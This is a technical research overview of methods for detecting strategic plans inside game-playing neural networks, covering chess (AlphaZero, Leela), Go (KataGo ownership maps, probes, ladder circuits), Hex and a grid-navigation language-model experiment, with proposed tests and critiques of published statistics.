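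Black's replies can also provide evidence. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to situations with several agents, where an observer infers whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. When a network plays both sides, a move by Black that makes sense only as a defence against b4 suggests the network predicts the minority attack. The move doesn't show whether the network would play for b5 as White.

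### What the moves cannot settle

Two networks could give the same probability to every move in every position, one by representing b5 and the other by combining thousands of unrelated patterns, so no number of tests of their move probabilities could tell them apart.

Even working out which goal fits the behaviour is hard. Arghal and colleagues cite work showing that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent perfectly maximises some objective, keeps doing so in every new environment, and acts in environments that the observer fully sees and can redesign. They doubt that language model agents meet these conditions. Chess networks don't meet the first two, since they make mistakes and play worse in unfamiliar positions. Everything a chess network does may also serve the single goal of winning. A player who wants b5 because it helps to win will behave like one who only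 wants to win and finds that b5 helps.

Mistakes make the inference even harder, because an action can look aimless when the agent has misjudged its situation. In the grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues used a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map, then looked at the steps that were wrong on the real grid. On average, 58% of them were right according to the reconstructed map. A chess network receives the whole board as input, but it can still misjudge what a move achieves. If it plays a4 in a position where b5 doesn't work, it may be aiming for b5 because it has misjudged that move, and only its activations could show this.

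### Dynamic concepts in AlphaZero

To find the reason for a sequence of moves, Schut and colleagues searched the network's activations for dynamic concepts, their term for directions that each account for a whole line of play, not a single position. They didn't use human labels. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports that probes on a large chess transformer read human concepts such as knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. This suggests one reason to avoid human labels, since a plan in the deeper layers may not match any concept that people have named.

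The method starts with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. These positions are likely to require something that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each one, the researchers compare AlphaZero's preferred search line with inferior lines, as they did for the Strategic Test Suite. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also treat a 10% gap in tries as a sign that a line is inferior. They leave out pairs of nearly equal lines because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

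They then run the network on every position in both lines. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations of one layer after $t$ plies of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same depth of an inferior line. The researchers look for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every depth } t\le T.$$

The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $v$. Minimising it leaves most weights at zero, so $v$ uses only a few activations. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to require a minimum gap between the two sides.

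In an invented example, a layer has only three activations and each line is three plies long. Subtracting the inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, −1, 1) after one ply, (−1, 3, 1) after two and (1, 1, 2) after three. Only the third activation is higher in the preferred line at every depth. With a minimum gap of 1, the solution gives this activation a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0.

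When a plan serves to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, they compare every second ply. They also add inferior lines that branch off from the preferred line after one or two plies, because a vector that must satisfy more comparisons is less likely to fit by accident or mix several meanings.

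A vector that meets the requirement at every depth may represent a shared aim, but it may also represent a simpler feature, because pieces and pawns tend to stay where they are. If the first move of the preferred line puts a rook on b1 and the inferior line doesn't, a vector that detects only this rook will score higher on the preferred line at every depth while the rook stays there. A stricter test would compare lines that begin with the same moves and separate later, or check whether the vector still works when White makes the preparatory moves in a different order.

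### Which vectors the researchers kept

The search yields many vectors, and some fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only vectors that could help another network learn. For each vector, they collected other positions in which it satisfies the same inequalities, and called these the concept's prototypes. Their student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

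Students that trained on prototypes improved more on unseen prototypes than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations. The prototype-trained students also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit may have come from the prototypes being instructive in general rather than from the concept they share.

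The researchers then filtered for novelty by rebuilding each vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, and again from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if the second reconstruction was more accurate no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%. Novelty is useful for teaching people something new, but it has no bearing on whether a network has a plan. A researcher looking for the minority attack should leave this filter out, because human players already know that plan and the filter could remove it.

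### The grandmaster study

To test whether people can learn these concepts, Schut and colleagues worked with four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. According to their preprint, a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

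| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, that average implies a standard error of at least 0.3, though the gain is still between two and three standard errors above zero.

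The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned mainly to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely with players who look for such moves anyway. They present the study as a proof of concept. It is also limited as evidence of plans, because people can learn from a line regardless of whether AlphaZero found it by pursuing an aim or by trying out many continuations.

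One of the puzzles shows what a dynamic concept can look like. On move nine, the grandmaster playing White put the bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero played Bg5, which provokes the pawn move ...h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The resulting position is the same as the grandmaster's except for the black pawn on h6. In AlphaZero's main line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn on h6 exposes Black's king, but it would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

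In this line, the reason for Bg5 lies several moves later, so one aim explains the sequence better than separate choices do. But the line comes from a tree search, which had tried the sacrifice before AlphaZero chose Bg5. The network by itself may favour Bg5 only because provoking ...h6 is often useful. The example is also closer to a combination than to a slow plan like the minority attack. Another of the published puzzles is more strategic. AlphaZero retreats the queen to c1 and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board, whereas most players would continue an attack on the king by capturing on h5 with a rook.

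Schut and colleagues look for one concept per plan, though they acknowledge that a plan may combine several. The minority attack, for instance, involves both gaining queenside space and creating a weak pawn. A method that finds one vector at a time could find either of these concepts without showing how the plan combines them.

### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

Poupart extended the idea to Leela, comparing lines and using sparse autoencoders to look for many features at once. From positions in about 20,000 games between computer programs, Poupart generated preferred and inferior lines using the network's own outputs, without a full tree search. Each training example joins the activations for the starting position with those for a later position in one of the lines.

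The autoencoder splits its features into two groups. Common features, $c$, should represent what the two lines share because they start from the same position. Differentiating features, $d$, should represent what distinguishes them. To encourage this split, the training adds a penalty:

$$\lVert c^+-c^-\rVert_1+\lVert d^+\odot d^-\rVert_1.$$

The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign marks the inferior one. The first term grows when a common feature has different values in the two lines. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two lists are multiplied number by number, so the second term grows when a differentiating feature is active in both lines.

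If the differentiating features capture the purpose of the preferred line, a probe should be able to use them to tell the two kinds of line apart. The results on new positions were weak:

| Features given to the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Differentiating | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| All | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of line, guessing gives an F1 score of about 0.5. Poupart writes that the common features do better than the differentiating ones, but the table shows the opposite. Either way, the difference is small.

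The low scores have several possible causes. The inferior lines came from sampling any move except the preferred one, and in many positions the second-best move is nearly as good. The autoencoder also appears to process one square at a time, and most squares look much the same in both lines. Some of its features are unhelpful. One mostly detects the corner square a1, and another is active almost everywhere in one line and inactive in others, like an entry in a lookup table. The features that Poupart could interpret relate to protecting a king and threatening with a rook, which are closer to tactics than to plans. The result is therefore weak evidence either way about whether Leela has strategic plans.

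### Decoding a whole sequence at once

A more direct approach is to read the coming moves from the network's activations. But a powerful probe might compute the moves itself. If it predicts one step at a time and takes its earlier predictions as input, it can get the first step from the activations and extrapolate the rest. For example, after predicting two steps to the right, it may predict a third only because people and programs often walk in straight lines.

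Arghal and colleagues reduced this risk by predicting ten steps at once. Their probe receives activations from three points in the language model's text, either just before the model starts its written reasoning or just after it finishes. The probe has a separate learned query for each step. Each query uses the same activations to output a probability for each of the four directions, without using the probe's predictions for earlier steps. If the ten predictions still form a sensible route, the information is more likely to come from the language model.

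The researchers measured how often the first $N$ predicted steps were all correct. Random guesses would all be correct with probability $0.25^N$. The best probe predicted the first step correctly in 66.5% of cases using activations from after the reasoning, and in 41.5% using activations from before it. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. The probe got the first five steps right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. The researchers think that reasoning shifts what the model's activations represent from the whole route towards the next step.

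Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If the goal lies up and to the right, a program that guesses only between those two directions would often have about a 3% chance of getting five steps right, compared with 0.1% for one that guesses among all four. The 7.3% is only about 22 of the 300 test routes. A better baseline would be a probe of the same kind that receives the grid instead of the activations.

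Arghal and colleagues varied the probe's size to check whether it was planning the route itself. A larger probe should be better at planning, but one with four layers did no better overall than one with two. With only 3,000 training routes, though, the larger probe may have overfitted. They also tried to change the model's actions by patching. Patching a single layer where the probes take their input had no effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the sequence the probe decodes.

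A probe that predicts all steps at once can mix up two equally likely plans. Suppose the model will go either up twice and then right twice, or right twice and then up twice. At every step, both directions have a probability of 50%, so the probe may combine steps from both plans into a route the model would never take. In chess, it could predict Rb1 from the minority attack followed by f3 from the central break. The researcher can check for this by training the probe to assign probabilities to complete plans as well as to single moves.

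Chess would require larger changes because, unlike the grid, it has an opponent. Suppose Black has two equally likely replies after each of White's moves, and each reply calls for a different answer. White's next five moves could then follow any of $2^4=16$ sequences, so even a perfect reading of White's intentions would predict all five correctly only about 6% of the time.

Giving the probe Black's replies in advance would remove this uncertainty, but it would also reveal White's moves. For example, if Black captures a pawn on b5, White must have put one there. A safer version would predict which plan moves White will make over the next ten turns, in any order. The probe would have one query for each of Rb1, a4, b4, b5, Ne2, f3 and e4, and the training label for each would be the share of rollouts in which the move occurs. The probe would still produce all its outputs at once, so it couldn't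 use a high score for b4 to predict b5.

The researcher could capture how White adapts by adding queries that each specify only Black's next reply, such as a pawn move to a5 or a knight move to d7. The probe would then predict how White's set of moves changes after that reply. Black's later moves would stay hidden, so the probe couldn't infer White's moves from them. If the network's plan is to play b5, the decoded set after ...a5 should include another way to prepare the push, such as a3 before b4. If the reply makes b5 pointless, the preparatory moves should all become less likely together. As with the other plan probes, the researcher should compare the results with those of a probe given only the board.

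## Plans that are regions: territory in Go and connection in Hex

The minority attack has one decisive move, the push to b5, so a researcher can check whether that move was played. Many plans in Go have no such move. A player who wants to own the left side of the board can get it with many different sets of moves, and often gets only part of it. The label for such a plan has to record how much of the area the player gets.

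### Frameworks, influence and secured territory

Go players place stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and never move them. A player can remove a group of connected enemy stones only by filling every empty intersection next to it. At the end of the game, each player scores a point for every intersection that their stones occupy or surround.

A few stones that face an open area already affect who will own it, because they will help in any fight that starts there. Go players call this long-range effect influence. A loosely outlined area is called a framework, and the opponent can still invade it and try to build a group there that is safe from capture. The area becomes secured territory once any such invasion would fail.

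Territory is usually secure only as long as its owner answers the opponent's threats. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, also uses a stricter notion, calling an area "pass-alive" if the opponent couldn't take it even with unlimited moves in a row. A framework is not secure in either sense, because its owner usually has to add more stones to keep it. A plan to turn the left side into territory is therefore partly about moves the player hasn't made yet.

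### KataGo's ownership map

For every intersection, KataGo predicts who will own it at the end of the game. It learns this from games against itself, in which the final owner of each point is known. The prediction for a point is

$$o = P(\text{the player to move owns it}) - P(\text{the opponent owns it}),$$

so it runs from −1 to +1. A value of 0.45 corresponds to a probability of 72.5% for the player to move, because 0.725 − 0.275 = 0.45.

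Wu added this output to speed up learning. The result of a game is a single win or loss, which doesn't show where the network misjudged the position. If it lost because it wrongly expected to keep the left side, the errors in its ownership map are concentrated there. In shorter training runs, training without the ownership and score targets took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that KataGo doesn't use the map during play, so changing the numbers on the map itself would not change its moves.

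*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the map is peculiar to KataGo by comparing KataGo with Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that has no ownership output (and is separate from Leela Chess Zero). The researchers sampled 50 positions from 70 games between AlphaGo and professional players. Leela Zero played each position to the end 200 times, and the researchers averaged the final ownership of each point that was empty in the sampled position.

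The correlation with KataGo's map was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, and it tended to rise as the game went on. The average error per point was mostly between 0.15 and 0.35, compared with about 0.67 for random values. Even in the positions with the largest errors, the two programs' maps broadly matched on which groups were safe and where the main boundaries lay.

The map therefore captures something general about how such games end, but the programs can differ a lot on individual points. Chance explains little of this difference, because 200 playouts give a standard error of only about 0.07 for a point that either player is equally likely to own. Researchers looking for changes in ownership should therefore compare maps from the same program.

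### Why an ownership map is a forecast

Suppose the left side has an average ownership of 0.45 for Black. Black may be planning to defend a framework there with several more moves, or the area may depend on a white group whose fate is already decided but hard for the network to judge. The ownership map looks the same in both cases.

The map also reflects moves the opponent will probably make. In the forum thread *Predicted ownership heatmaps*, Wu, under the name lightvector, posted early maps of various corner positions. In one, Black has a single stone in the corner, and a nearby empty point leans towards White. Wu explained that White often plays there later and ends up owning the point. In another thread, *KataGo does not show influence* (2019), a contributor argued that "expected control" describes the map better than "influence", the term users sometimes use. Wu confirmed there that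 the map predicts ownership.

Probing for strictly secured (pass-alive) territory wouldn't help either. KataGo receives these areas as part of its input, so finding them would show only that this information is still present in the network. A test for a plan has to isolate the part of the forecast that depends on the player's future moves.

### A test for intended territory

The following test is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. The researcher runs two sets of rollouts from the same position. In the first, both sides play normally. In the second, whenever Black would play in the region during its next three turns, Black plays elsewhere instead. White plays normally in both. The researcher then reads KataGo's ownership map for the resulting boards, from Black's point of view, and averages it over the region and the rollouts. The measure is

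$$D = \bar o_{\text{normal}} - \bar o_{\text{elsewhere}}.$$

If the average is 0.45 after normal play and 0.15 when Black plays elsewhere, $D$ is 0.30. In a region of 40 points, Black's expected lead falls from 18 points to 6, so two thirds of that lead depends on moves that Black has not yet made.

This version is too strict for ordinary territory, because Black can lose even a solid corner by ignoring three threats in a row. A second version lets Black answer a white move in the region but not play there first.

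| Region | Normal play | Black plays elsewhere | Black only answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Solid corner | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Side with a white group that is hard to judge | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The corner is secure in the usual sense because Black can keep it by answering White's moves. Black can keep the framework only by playing there first. The last region has the same ownership as the framework in normal play, but very little of that ownership depends on Black's next moves.

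The researcher also needs a rule for choosing the region. Cerioli and colleagues select empty points whose ownership is between 0.05 and 0.75 for either player, join neighbouring points into zones, and split zones where ownership varies too much. For this test, the region should also include a margin around the zone, because Black can defend a framework with a stone just outside it.

The replacement moves need care too. If Black's move elsewhere threatens something large, the framework survives only because White has to respond there instead of invading. Having Black pass would avoid this, but players rarely pass in the middle of a game, and KataGo's input shows recent passes. A better choice is a move that affects the estimated chance of winning no more than a pass would, which Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call a meaningless move in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*

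However, even meaningless stones can disrupt a network's output. Lan and colleagues searched for the most harmful ones and found two-stone additions that made KataGo, with a short search, choose a losing move in 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Randomly chosen stones should cause fewer such errors. As a control, the researcher can add the same stones to the starting position and let Black play normally. If the region's ownership stays near 0.45, the stones themselves did not cause the fall.

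The closest existing measurement is by Cerioli and colleagues, who added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how ownership changed elsewhere to find areas that depend on each other. They did not keep a player out of a region. Existing software may be enough for the proposed test, since a library that controls KataGo has options to report ownership and exclude moves, according to its documentation on docs.rs.

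### Reading and changing the intended region

A large $D$ shows that the forecast depends on moves the network would make, but the network may choose each of those moves for a separate reason. The researcher has to look at the activations to find out whether the network represents the region as an aim.

A probe that predicts ownership from KataGo's last layer would add little, because the network already outputs that prediction. The probe should instead predict $D$ from earlier layers, more accurately than a model given only the board or only the ownership map. A good test would use pairs of regions with the same ownership but very different values of $D$, such as the framework and the side with the unclear group.

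It should also be able to read the whole board. Haoxing Du found in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) that Leela Zero mostly stores information about a point at that point. But it stores its estimate of who is winning in checkerboard patterns across the board, and uses the top edge to store information about passing. A network could likewise store an aim for the left side somewhere else on the board.

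The intervention can follow the plan-swap test for chess. It uses positions in which Black has about equal prospects building a framework on the left or at the top. If the network normally builds on the left, the researcher edits an earlier layer to make the top the aim. Black should then add stones that enlarge the framework at the top, defend it against invasions, and end up owning more of it than after a random edit of the same size.

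The researcher must measure that outcome with the unedited network. The policy and the ownership map both depend on the earlier layers, so an edit could change the forecast but not the plan, for example by raising the map's value for the top from 0.20 to 0.60 without changing any move.

Trades make it harder to measure how long such a plan lasts. Black may let White take the left side in exchange for the top. Suppose each region has 40 points, and the exchange changes ownership as follows (again invented):

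| | Left | Top | Black's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.45 (18 points) | 0.05 (2 points) | 20 points |
| After | −0.20 (−8 points) | 0.70 (28 points) | 20 points |

The persistence measure for the left side alone would show an abandoned plan. White's invasion may have forced Black to improvise, or Black may have intended from the start to defend the left only if White played at the top, and to take the top otherwise. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can check whether the probe predicted, before White invaded, that Black would gain the top if White invaded the left. If it did, the plan covered both regions and Black was still following it after the trade.

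### Strategic terms in Go networks

Nobody has run these tests, but researchers have probed Go networks for related concepts. For *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 10,000 games that volunteers had annotated for other players. They trained linear probes to predict whether the comment on a position mentions a given Go term. They probed two policy networks, one trained on human games and the other through self-play. For comparison, they also probed for four local patterns that a program can identify by rule, such as a row of four stones of one colour.

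The table gives the AUROC, for which guessing scores 0.5:

| What the probe predicts | Network trained on human games | Network trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Local patterns (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Moyo" (framework) | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| "Influence" | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| "Atari" (a threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Territory" | 0.63 | 0.66 |

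Local patterns were easiest to read in early layers, and the terms in later ones. The probes scored lower on the terms than on the patterns, but much of that gap comes from the labels, so it is weak evidence that the networks represent tactics much better than strategy. The term labels came from commentators, who leave obvious things unmentioned and sometimes mention things that never happen on the board. Probes for the word "wall" scored only 0.70 and 0.74, although probes identified walls almost perfectly when a rule supplied the labels. Among the terms, the strategic "moyo" also scored higher than the tactical "atari".

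These results show that the networks contain information related to what people call a framework, or "moyo", but not that a network intends to build one. The comments describe human games, and a probe might predict "moyo" partly from how early the position occurs in the game.

### Connections in Hex

In Hex, too, the aim extends across the board. Players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain of pieces. Pieces never move or leave the board. A basic pattern is the bridge, two separated pieces that both touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player takes the other, so the connection is already secure. A bridge is like territory in Go that a player can keep by answering the opponent's moves.

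In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed AlphaZero-type networks for nine such concepts. They called a concept short-term if using it is enough to win, usually because the pattern already connects to the player's edges, and long-term otherwise. Probes detected long-term concepts best in the middle layers and short-term ones best in the last layers. This suggests looking for regional plans in the middle layers too. However, a bridge counts as "long-term" if it doesn't yet decide the game, so it may not be part of any plan the network has.

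The researchers also tested whether the programs act on these concepts. By the end of training, the programs could use the bridge and the other connecting patterns to win. Filling a cell is a wasted move if the cell is "dead", meaning that filling it cannot affect the result, or "captured", meaning that one player can make it dead. Probes could detect both kinds of cell, though less well than the other concepts. Even so, the programs filled such cells in about 25% of the tests.

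Lovering and colleagues suggest that the Hex program may waste a move when this doesn't change the outcome. A Go network that is far ahead might likewise let White destroy its framework because it will win anyway, so tests for intended territory should use close games. The Hex study included no interventions, so it can't show whether the program fails to use a concept because it fails to represent it.

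### Language models and the ladder

A Go program that explains its moves in words might offer an easier way to learn its plans. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested knowledge of atari and sente in LoGos, a language model for Go that they had trained further on Go terms, win rates and human comments. An atari leaves a group one move from capture. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it, which lets the player keep the initiative. A player who keeps the initiative can strengthen a framework before the opponent invades.

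In one test, the researchers created 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the placement of one stone, so that the same move is atari in one position and not in the other. The model classified both correctly in only 14.6% of pairs. Another test used 500 positions in which one move was atari but the opponent could safely ignore it, and a different move was much better. The model clearly favored one of the two moves in only 9% of these positions, and in those it chose the better move 46.7% of the time.

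When the model labelled a move atari, it also tended to favour that move, even when the label or the preference was wrong. This is a correlation in one model, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the label causes the preference. But if a model mislabels one-move threats, its comments would be poor labels for a plan that spans half the board.

Researchers have explained more of how a network handles the ladder, a tactical sequence in which one player threatens capture on every move and the other keeps escaping diagonally. The chase ends in capture at the edge of the board unless it reaches one of the escaping player's stones, called a ladder breaker. Haoxing Du compared 50 pairs of boards, each pair having one board with a breaker and one without. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

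Patching a single channel in each of the first five layers, 1,805 numbers in total, reproduced 79.9% of this difference in log probability. The rest of the computation was spread over many components. The channel also responds to the breaker when there is no ladder. Du found other channels whose activations looked like the ladder being played out, but they had no causal role in the behaviour. An ownership map that looks like a plan can also lack a causal role in the network's choice of moves.

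The ladder suited patching because one stone decides whether it works and one move continues it. A framework rarely depends on a single stone, and Black can strengthen it in many ways. A patching experiment on a framework would therefore have to measure who ends up owning the region over many continuations.
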